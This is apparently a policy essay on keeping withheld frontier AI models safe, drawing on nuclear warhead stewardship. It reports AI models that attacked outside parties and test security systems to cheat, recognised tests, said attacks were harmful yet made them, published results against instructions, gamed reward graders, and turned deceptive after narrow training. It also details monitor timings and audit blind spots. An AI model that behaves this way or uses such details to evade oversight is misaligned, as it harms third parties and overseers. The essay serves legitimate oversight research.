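### How OpenAI sorted its Astra work

In the summer of 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and at AISI attacked parties outside the tests. OpenAI then had to decide quickly which uses of its most capable models could continue, and it soon faced the same decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter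 security rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describe how the company sorted the work.

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where runs could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Stopped straight after the incident; OpenAI then reviewed workloads one by one |
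| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August |
| Astra training and tests that met the new rules | Allowed to run |
| Other Astra training and tests | Many still paused on 18 August, with safety and alignment work first in line to move to the new environments |
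| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held back on 1 September |

OpenAI first required runs to stop if the model could execute code or access the internet, which puts the company's limit near the bottom of the fourth rung. Its monitoring rules also depended on tool access. From 7 August, they covered every use of Astra with tools, not only training and tests.

OpenAI bases its isolation rules on the assumption that individual barriers will fail. Any workload that runs model-written code must run in a stronger sandbox (a sealed-off environment), and so must any software that might be compromised by processing a model's output. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It is also building automated attacks to test these boundaries continuously.

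OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads.

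Using about 20% more computation would be a heavy burden on a company's whole research programme but a small one on occasional tests of a shelved model. A test that uses 500 chip-hours would need about 100 more. The delay is a bigger problem, because an agent can do a great deal in an hour. The developer of a shelved model has no customers or training schedule to consider, so it could have the first alert stop the run automatically and let staff investigate afterwards.

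OpenAI could also learn from the work it allowed to continue. Its rules are harder to apply to a shelved model, because the company was deciding how to resume normal work and a shelved model has none. By default, a shelved model should not run at all, and each test needs a reason.

### What internal audits have found

Researchers have tested how much a developer could learn from limited runs by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking people who don't know the aim to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. Three of four teams found the aim. Those three had the weights and the training data, and they studied the model's internal activity, searched the data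 and questioned the model. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the aim.

This result favours access to internals, but it doesn't show that internals are enough. The successful teams also let the model write answers, and all of them knew there was something to find. The result also suggests that, in addition to the baseline described earlier, a developer should keep the training data in searchable form, because a later audit may depend on it.

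Automated auditors have done less well. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the same puzzle. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of single investigations, and pooling findings from many investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools for reading internals sometimes helped its auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools for questioning the model from outside. Using those tools on a shelved model would require working on the third rung or higher.

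A clean audit at these success rates is weak evidence. Suppose assessors believe there is a 10% chance that a shelved model has a hidden aim, and use an audit that would find one 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

An audit with a 75% success rate would bring it below 3%, but four teams are too few to establish such a rate. A real hidden aim might also be harder or easier to find than a planted one.

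### Models that recognise a test

The fourth rung depends on the model treating a simulation as it would treat real work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Those models are well over a year old, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since shown more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so a model shelved today would probably score higher.

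This makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI built a simulation in which a model faced its hardest hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result is firm evidence of a fault, because it shows that the model will attack in at least some settings. Astra's result could mean that training had removed the tendency, or that a more capable model recognized the test.

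Reading the model's internal activity may help separate these explanations, since recognition of a test might leave a trace there even when the model doesn't mention it. In its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI argued for audits that go beyond a model's written reasoning. On the second rung, staff could pass transcripts of old tests through a shelved model and look for such a trace before deciding how far to trust its scores.

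### AISI's replays

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) is the most direct published comparison between what a model says and what it does. AISI replayed the situation from its July test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and varied the details. In one variation, AISI told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when AISI asked about attacking in a separate question, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

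Those separate questions are third-rung evidence, and they would have misled anyone who used them to predict how the model would act on a task with tools. The model could correctly say that it should not take an action and still take it. If a developer shelved a model because it oversteps its tasks, short answers that show good judgment are therefore no reason to relax the safeguards.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, but the replays alone can't show how much of it would remain in a setting the models took to be genuine.

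Replays are a promising way to study a shelved model. Staff start the model from a recorded situation just before the decision that matters, so they can examine one step without repeating hours of autonomous work. They can give it imitation tools and no network access, let it take that step, stop the run, and change a single detail before the next attempt. The method requires complete transcripts and copies of the original tools, and it can only revisit situations that somebody recorded.

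## Judging the evidence each year

Once a year, officials judge the combined evidence from inspections, ageing studies, simulations and partial experiments, each of which covers only a narrow question about a warhead. President Clinton ordered these annual reviews in August 1995, when he settled his position on the test ban treaty, and Congress made them a legal requirement in 2002. At the end of each review, named officials sign letters telling the President whether the warheads are still safe and reliable, and whether making sure would require exploding one.

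### From the laboratories to the president

At Los Alamos, each annual assessment takes nearly 14 months, so it starts before the last one has finished. More than 1,000 people contribute to a document of about 100 pages, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*. For Sandia's assessment, at least one weapon of each type goes to the Pantex plant for examination. Sandia also has a machine that subjects hardware to acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time, because parts react differently to the combination.

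*Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets the order of the review. The head of each laboratory assesses every warhead type that laboratory is responsible for. The NNSA may appoint a "dual validation team" from the rival design laboratory, so that Livermore's experts evaluate a Los Alamos warhead or the reverse. The team has access to surveillance and nuclear test data for the whole stockpile, and must make its own calculations and pursue its own experiments.

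Dual validation is optional, but each laboratory head must set up at least one red team, with experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment and any dual validation. The red team reports to the laboratory head, whose work it has criticised, but the head must summarise and discuss its findings in the final report. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* describes three independent teams that make their own assessments before the director, Laura McGill, signs Sandia's letter.

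The laboratory heads must report to the Secretary of Energy by 1 December. The commander of Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, reports to the Secretary of Defense by the same date. The commander must also consider whether other weapons or measures could do the job if one type of weapon proved deficient.

By 1 February the two secretaries pass all the reports to the President. They may add their own comments and conclusions but may not change the reports. The President has until 15 March to forward everything to Congress. If the President misses that deadline, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March. All these submissions are classified, so the public knows the results only from what officials choose to say.

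### What a director may say

Each official must state whether any underground nuclear tests are necessary to resolve a problem. An official who thinks so must name the tests and explain why nothing else would work. The officials must also list tests that are not necessary but might be valuable, and state how ready the country is to carry them out. They must disclose anything that makes it harder for them to judge the weapons accurately. A director who had lost key staff or access to data would therefore have to report the loss, even if the warheads seemed fine.

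A director who asks for a test may be contradicting the President's policy. The U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* reproduces an older version of a law that barred the President's representatives from punishing or constraining directors for giving their individual views to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. Congress rewrote that passage in 2013. In 2024 it also required directors to send Congress an unclassified notice within 15 days of deciding that a federal regulation could make it harder to maintain the stockpile without nuclear tests.

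Directors can recommend a test but can't order one. In 1995 Clinton promised that he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test if the two secretaries could no longer certify a weapon type critical to deterrence.

### Is stewardship enough?

When the Senate debated the treaty in October 1999, six former defence secretaries, including James Schlesinger and Dick Cheney, wrote to oppose it. They argued that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline without nuclear tests, and that stewardship was years from maturity and might never adequately replace tests. Paul Robinson, then head of Sandia, told senators that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. The treaty's supporters thought the country could live with that uncertainty if it kept paying for the programme and could leave the treaty in an emergency.

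The National Academies sided with the supporters twice. Their 2002 study concluded that the United States could keep its confidence in the existing stockpile under a test ban if the programme had enough money and spent it on the right work. Their 2012 study reached a similar conclusion and found that the laboratories' technical abilities were better than the first committee had expected. Both conclusions were conditional, and GAO's later findings about staffing, ageing research and the Scorpius machine show that the conditions are not always easy to meet.

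Navy Times reports that some experts still think only explosive tests can verify the safety and reliability of ageing warheads. These critics differ from the Academies partly over what they want to know. The Academies asked whether the laboratories could find and resolve the problems likely to arise, whereas the critics worry that small changes could add up to a failure nobody foresaw. Miller and Kidder disagreed over the same concern in 1987.

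In May 2026 Senator Jack Reed said that the directors had certified for 25 consecutive years that there was no technical need to test. This record counts against the prediction that confidence would steadily decline. It is weaker evidence that the warheads would work, because the letters all rely on the same archive of tests and similar codes, and an error in either could be repeated from year to year.

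### The directive of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. According to the Hoover Institution, nobody knew at first what kind of test he meant. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not include nuclear explosions (Madhani 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*).

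The administration later left more testing options open. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that "equal basis" did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere and that China and Russia set the standard. ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* reports that Yeaw gave no date. In March Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, did not rule out full-scale underground tests.

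Officials responsible for the weapons kept saying that they did not need an explosive test. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, endorsed the latest certification that same week in March. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026), a transcript of a hearing on 13 May, records Wright telling Senator Jacky Rosen that explosive tests were not needed to assure reliability, but that the President might have other reasons for ordering one.

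The committee's chairman told Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, to give his opinion but not say what he would recommend to the President. Williams then agreed with Wright about the technical need and called testing a "multidimensional problem" with geopolitical and political sides. At his confirmation hearing, Williams had said he would not advise testing.

Supporters of a test have offered several political reasons, one of which is to match rivals. The United States accuses Russia and China of secret nuclear explosions in 2019 and 2020, and *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports Yeaw's argument that suspected Chinese tests justify American preparations. Both countries deny the accusations, and the monitoring data on the Chinese event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Another reason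 is bargaining power. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) reports that officials in Trump's first term discussed testing to gain leverage in arms talks with Moscow and Beijing.

Opponents of testing reply that other countries would gain more from it than the United States. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that rivals would follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, accepts that very low-yield tests would provide extra information but does not think stewardship needs it, according to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*. A test ordered to impress a rival might also teach the laboratories little, because it would not be designed to resolve a doubt about a particular warhead.

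The United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used chemical explosives. NNSA (2026) says the aim was to improve detection of "decoupled" nuclear tests, in which a country explodes a weapon inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. On 9 October, the Arms Control Association's director still described American nuclear testing as a threat. As far as public reports show, the country had not carried out a nuclear test by the end of November 2026.

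### Keeping the ability to test

ExchangeMonitor's *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (2025) reports that if the President ordered an underground nuclear test, the NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare it, or six to ten months for a simple one. A simple test would show little more than whether the weapon exploded. To investigate a fault, scientists would need instruments close to the explosion, and these take longer to design and install.

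The option to test makes the annual letters more credible even if nobody ever uses it. A director who reports that no test is necessary is making a choice, because a different answer could lead to a test. If testing were physically impossible, a director with doubts would have much less reason to raise them. The option also lets officials accept a small doubt today, knowing that they could settle it if it grew. But a wait of two or three years is too long to help in a crisis, and critics of testing could reasonably object that keeping a site ready makes it easier to test for political reasons.

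For a shelved model, the equivalent fallback is a long run with tools under the strictest isolation available. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a question arises which only such a run could settle. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such question is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The developer should therefore keep the option open, even if it hopes never to use it, by maintaining the isolated machines, a working serving stack, trained staff and enough custodians to unlock the weights. A team could rehearse once a year with a harmless retired model and record the time from the order to the first valid result. If the rehearsal took six months, the assessors would know not to expect a quick answer about the real model.

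### Who checks the certifiers

The laboratories assess weapons that they designed, and the stewardship programme pays their staff. They could benefit from a reassuring letter, which supports the view that the programme works, or from a worrying one, which can support the case for a larger budget or a new factory. Their assessments could therefore be biased in either direction, and outsiders need to see the evidence to tell which.

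The NNSA made that harder in July 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had requested JASON's new summary on plutonium ageing under freedom of information law. The document was marked unclassified, but the agency blacked out all of it, according to the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The agency had made the summaries of JASON's two previous studies public. Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the group, asked whether the NNSA was suppressing findings that weakened its case for making new pits quickly.

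When the summary became public, it gave each side some support and did not justify the suspicion that the redaction had raised. But nobody outside could have known that in July.

The chair of the safety board that oversees weapons sites made a similar complaint to Congress over the summer, writing that the board could not get unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). By contrast, another section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires plans to give every weapons laboratory full access to all weapons data for peer review. The laboratories are well placed to check each other's physics, but because they share a funder, their peer review is a poor check on their common interests.

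The value of a clean letter depends on how likely its author would be to report a problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a weapon has a fault that requires a test. If a director who knew of such a fault would report it 80% of the time, a clean letter reduces the chance of a fault to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

If fear for a job or a budget cut that to 20%, the same letter would leave the chance at about 4%, almost where it started. Protecting dissent therefore makes warnings more likely and reassuring letters more informative.

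### An annual letter for a shelved model

A developer could adopt most of this procedure, but it would be better to have a separate signatory for each of the four claims, because a single signature under a statement that the model is "safe" would not show which part of the argument was weak. The person in charge of storage would sign for the file, the head of security for custody, the head of capability testing for the capability limit, and the head of alignment for behaviour. None of them should earn a bonus if the model is released. The chief executive would sign the overall safety case and could add comments, but could not edit the four letters.

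The role of the rival laboratory is harder to fill. Another AI company would have the right skills but also a commercial interest in the weights. A government body such as AISI has less of a conflict of interest. Its experts could work inside the developer's building, starting from the stored transcripts and recordings of internal activity. They should calculate their own margin before they see the developer's. If the developer calculates a ratio of 2.0 and the reviewers calculate 0.9, the board would learn more from the disagreement than from an average of the two.

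A shelved model has no equivalent of Strategic Command, because nobody relies on the model to do a job. But a national security agency could contribute something similar by reporting which attackers might now want the weights and what defenders could do if the developer's claims turned out to be false.

Each signatory would also have to answer a version of the testing question:

- Is a run of the model necessary to resolve any doubt about the claim?
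- If so, which run, and why would records, related models or a more limited run not be enough?
- Which runs would be useful but are not necessary?
- How soon could staff carry them out safely?

Any signatory or reviewer should be able to attach a dissent, which would go unaltered to the company's board and to a government body outside the company. A written dissent about custody or capability could also suspend all runs until the outside reviewers had answered it. Delaying a run of a shelved model usually does very little harm, though the same power might be too disruptive in a product team. An objector could still abuse the rule to prevent the run that would prove the objection wrong, so the outside reviewers should have a deadline and the authority to approve the run.

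### When the safety case runs out

An annual date suits plutonium, which ages slowly. In the running example, the model's margin stays at 30 points while the uncertainty starts at 15 and grows by 12.5 points a year. After one year the ratio is 30 / 27.5, or 1.09, so an annual review would catch the problem only about ten weeks before the ratio reached 1. If the developer wants the ratio to stay above 1.5, the uncertainty must not exceed 20 points, and the case expires after

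(20 − 15) / 12.5 = 0.4 years

or a little under five months. The expiry date should follow from this calculation, and the review has to start early enough to finish before then. If retests of retired models show that the uncertainty is growing more slowly, the developer can lengthen the interval.

A warhead stays in the stockpile even if the letters about it miss their deadline, but an expired safety case for a model should automatically suspend permission to run the model. The board should then have to decide what to do with the file.

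Some events can't wait for the next date.

| Event | Claim in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The stored file no longer matches its fingerprint | File | Isolate the copy and compare it with the others |
| An intruder gets into any system that holds keys or access logs | Custody | Replace the keys and trace every copy |
| A new method raises a comparable model's score by more than 10 points | Capability | Recalculate the margin and consider a retest |
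| A sibling model shows a fault that nobody had tested for | Behaviour | Search the old transcripts for the same fault |
| The developer replaces the monitor or the serving stack | Behaviour | Suspend runs until staff have tested the new set-up |
| The last person who understands the baseline resigns | All four | Interview that person and rehearse with the successors |

Listing a resignation alongside an intrusion corresponds to the American rule that officials must report anything that impairs their own judgement. Someone also needs to watch for the listed events. New elicitation methods appear constantly, so a full review of each one would exhaust the reviewers and eventually become a formality. A small team could check each event within a week and open a full review only if the event might use up a stated share of the margin.

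### What the rules require of a model never released

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly addresses these issues. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from storing a model. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights, and must review it at least once a year. They must also send a state agency summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law gives dissenters some support by protecting employees responsible for addressing such risks if they report serious dangers.

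SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year, but not each stored model. A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a particular model until it deploys that model. The quarterly summaries cover risk from internal use, and a shelved model has no ordinary internal use, so they could leave it out. Requiring the summaries to cover stored frontier models too would fill much of the gap.

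The European Union's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, is stronger on security. Signatories agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless the model is less capable than one already available to download. The code also has good triggers for a new assessment, such as access to more tools, a larger computing budget or a marked improvement in evaluation methods. Signatories should generally update their reports on their most capable models on the EU market at least every six months. But a company has to provide the full report only when it places a model on the market, so a shelved model might never have a report to update.

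Company rules have much the same gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A model that fails either review and is shelved doesn't move to a new stage, so these requirements would not prompt another review.

Outside auditors could judge the evidence each year. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 53 has no such requirement. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model miss too much, and that they also need its weights, its internal activity and documents about how the developer built it. For a shelved model, auditors would have to get that access on the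 developer's premises, since sending them the weights would create another copy that could be stolen. The developer should not be free to replace an auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion, so a regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer.

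## Returning, altering or destroying a shelved model

When a shelved model's safety case expires, the developer's board must decide whether to renew the case and keep the model in storage, put the model into use (with or without changing it first), or delete it.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after its automated order router started running code unused since 2003. The US markets regulator, the SEC, explains how this happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

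The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had also done this, using a counter to stop once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter elsewhere in the program, which left Power Peg without a working way to stop, and they did not retest it. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code.

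In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a colleague to check the work. When the programme opened, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

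An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They also had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so they looked for the fault while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it.

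Nobody at Knight decided to bring Power Peg back, and a shelved model could also return by accident if its weights stayed on a live server and someone reused its name or address for a newer model. The developer should therefore remove it from every live machine. For a planned return, a lack of trouble in storage is no evidence that the model still works, since Power Peg had also caused no trouble for seven years. Knight installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the early stages gave no warning because the orders that used the code began only on 1 August.

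### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more careful return. The company had trained an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one case it published a result on a public website, although staff had told it to post only on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but others had already seen and used the method.

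OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. A new monitor evaluated the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor could pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

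OpenAI points out that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay, because its output is partly random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well in a replay, the monitor has nothing to catch. Suppose a developer has recordings of 20 failures, and the model repeats the fault in 30% of replays. Replaying each recording once gives the monitor about six faults to catch. Even if it catches all six, it could still miss up to 39% of faults at 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05. Replaying each recording ten times would produce about 60 faults, and catching them all would lower that upper limit to about 5%, although 60 faults from 20 situations are less varied than faults from 60 different situations.

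OpenAI had recent experience with the model and software that still ran, which a developer might not have after years of storage. Its experience also suggests that a shelved model never used for real work may have faults that tests cannot reveal. Good test results are therefore a reason to begin limited use, but full use needs evidence from that limited use.

### Returning in stages

A developer could divide a return into five stages, starting with the lower rungs of the ladder of runs.

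| Stage | Evidence needed before it starts | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the file and serving stack | A current safety case and tested safeguards | Any unexplained difference from the baseline |
| Replays and new tests in isolation | A rebuilt stack that matches the baseline recordings | The old fault occurs more often than a limit set beforehand |
| Real work by a few trained staff, with results kept on isolated machines | A monitor that catches the old faults in replays | A serious unauthorised action or a monitor failure |
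| Wider internal use | A clean run of the planned length | The same events, or a serious fault that no test had shown |
| Restricted release | The full assessment that a new model would need | Severe harm, or more fault reports than staff can investigate |

Each stage should expose the model to more real work than the last, but the increase has to be modest. After n tasks without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many tasks, it could produce

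3/n × 10n = 30 failures

however large n is. If the next stage is only twice as large, the figure is 6. A developer should therefore choose the increase according to how many failures it could catch and withstand. With a monitor that stops nine failures in ten, a tenfold increase might still let three through.

The stop conditions need a direct connection to the controls, which Knight's $2 million limit lacked. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra have this connection. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, but when another company's software is using the model, the task stops. A returning model that is stopped should go back into storage. Knight's attempted repair shows the danger of falling back on an older set-up that nobody has retested.

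The developer can also hold back the riskiest uses for longer. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. A model withheld for overstepping its tasks might return without tools that can change files or send messages.

### Extending the life of a warhead

Weapons engineers have long experience of altering a system they can't fully test. In a life extension programme, they replace a warhead's ageing parts so that it can serve for another 20 to 30 years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009), they modernise the non-nuclear parts, which they can test, and copy the nuclear parts as closely as possible.

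Engineers reproduced Fogbank for the W76 warhead but improved the system that supplies its boost gas, to add enough margin to offset any uncertainty from the other changes.

An exact copy of a nuclear weapon is hard to make. A 1987 Livermore report quoted by the Congressional Research Service argued that batches of material always differ, suppliers go out of business, and documents never specify everything that might matter. Three weapons scientists had been more hopeful in a 1978 letter to President Carter, suggesting that if safety rules banned a material, the few workers who still needed to use it could wear plastic suits.

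Linton Brooks, a former head of the NNSA, worried about the combined effect of many small differences. Cold War designers had worked "very close to performance cliffs", Brooks said, and each change moved a warhead a little further from the design the laboratories had tested.

### Replace or refurbish?

Congress first funded the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed answer to this problem, in fiscal year 2005. Missiles now carried fewer warheads, so each could be heavier, and designers could use the extra weight for wider margins. The first version would have had the yield of the W76 and the weight of the heavier W88. Its designers planned to stay close to designs the laboratories had tested before 1992, but they would not explode the new warhead.

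Supporters argued that a new design with wide margins would be easier to certify than an old one with thin margins and a growing list of changes. Critics replied that any new product has "birth defects". They said decades of inspection had removed these from the old warheads, but a defect in a new one might force the country to resume testing. The physicist Richard Garwin expected confidence in the old designs to grow as computing improved, just as confidence in their pits already had. Others trusted neither approach and wanted to resume testing. Congress gave the NNSA no money for the programme in fiscal year 2008, and the Obama administration cancelled it in its 2010 budget.

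JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) found no evidence that accumulated changes had made it riskier to certify the deployed warheads. It concluded that methods similar to those already used could extend the warheads' lives for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". It said the difficulty of certifying a warhead depended on the design's details and margins, not simply on whether engineers had refurbished or replaced its parts. It also warned that surveillance was becoming inadequate.

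The laboratory directors thought this summary too reassuring. Hunter (2010), in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*, argued on Sandia's behalf that the finding applied only to the nuclear parts, and that accumulated changes in the other parts did reduce confidence and eventually affected the whole warhead. Hunter also objected that the military had relaxed some of its requirements to fit what the warheads could do. JASON had mentioned these changes but attributed them to a better understanding of the original designs. Lugo, in *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*, reported that Michael Anastasio, the head of Los Alamos, cautioned against assuming that future knowledge would increase confidence.

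JASON's finding is convincing for the changes the laboratories had made by 2009, which they had deliberately kept small, but it gives much less support to larger changes. Sandia's objection matters less than it first appears, because engineers can test the non-nuclear parts and replace any that fail.

The United States now pursues both approaches. The NNSA expects to finish the first life-extended W80-4 in 2027 and to start producing a new submarine warhead, the W93, in the mid-2030s (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026). The W93's nuclear components will all follow designs that the country has already tested and deployed, according to The Washington Times (2024). This is close to the reasoning behind the cancelled warhead. Budget documents also contain hints of three novel weapons, according to *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026).

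### Narrow training, broad changes

A model is harder to repair than a warhead in one respect, because its weights don't divide neatly into parts. An engineer can replace a warhead's battery without touching its plutonium core, but training that improves one of a model's behaviors can change others.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The altered model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions mostly unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for an altered version of the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

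Training on secure code did not cause this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

A developer repairing a shelved model would use good examples, so these experiments don't imply that the repair would corrupt it. But they do show that testing only the trained skill can miss a much larger change in the model's other behavior. A well-meaning developer could still corrupt the model, since later researchers have produced emergent misalignment with examples that each looked harmless on their own.

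The usual test for the effect has only eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, before and after training on each of 13 datasets. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, their measure of change is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that deceives in 50% of cases before training and 70% afterwards has a Δ of 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The average change ranged from 0.565 in the most affected model to 0.001 in the least, with no clear relation to model size. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 across all behaviours but 0.425 for deception. Training on one dataset of wrong mathematics produced a score of zero on the eight-question test but raised deception by 0.31 on average.

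Domingues and colleagues relied on AI judges and trained each model only once on each dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a developer that withheld a model because it was deceptive should not rely on a short general test after retraining it. Even a good result on a longer test would not prove that the deception was gone. The researchers cite 2026 research in which some remedies only hid the misalignment, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular cue.

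A developer may be able to foresee some side effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards. If this also works for the largest models, the developer could get an early warning by passing fixed text through the shelved model before changing any weights.

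### When an altered model needs a new baseline

The division between nuclear and non-nuclear parts has a rough equivalent in the line between the weights and everything around them.

| Change | Old evidence that still applies | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor or classifier | The file check and capability tests run without safeguards | Behaviour under the new protections |
| New tools or standing instructions | The file check | Behaviour, and capability if the tools could extend it |
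| New chips or serving software | The file check | A sample of every test, after comparing internal activity |
| Any further training | None directly; old results become forecasts | Everything, as a new baseline |

Even brief training should count as making a new model. The capability tests have to include attempts to undo the repair, because a thief could retrain the model to do the same. If the altered model will be shelved again, its new baseline should be as complete as the original's.

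Unlike weapons engineers, a developer can alter a copy of a model and keep the original. It can give both versions the same tests to see what changed. It can also avoid the slow drift that worried Brooks by starting every repair from the original weights. If it builds each repair on the last, it should still compare the result with the original. Five successive repairs that each raise the rate of false reports by one percentage point would all pass a check that allows two points per repair, but together they would raise the rate by five points.

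The risk depends on how the developer trains the model. Training on finished examples doesn't require the model to write anything, so the work stays close to the second rung of the ladder. In reinforcement learning, the model has to act so that its actions can be scored, which requires the same isolation as a test with tools.

A developer will often do better to train a new model than to repair the old one. The developer can test a new model extensively before release, whereas critics of the replacement warhead feared defects that nobody could find without a nuclear test. Repairing the old model makes most sense when retraining from scratch would cost too much or when researchers want to study the repair itself.

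### When public models catch up

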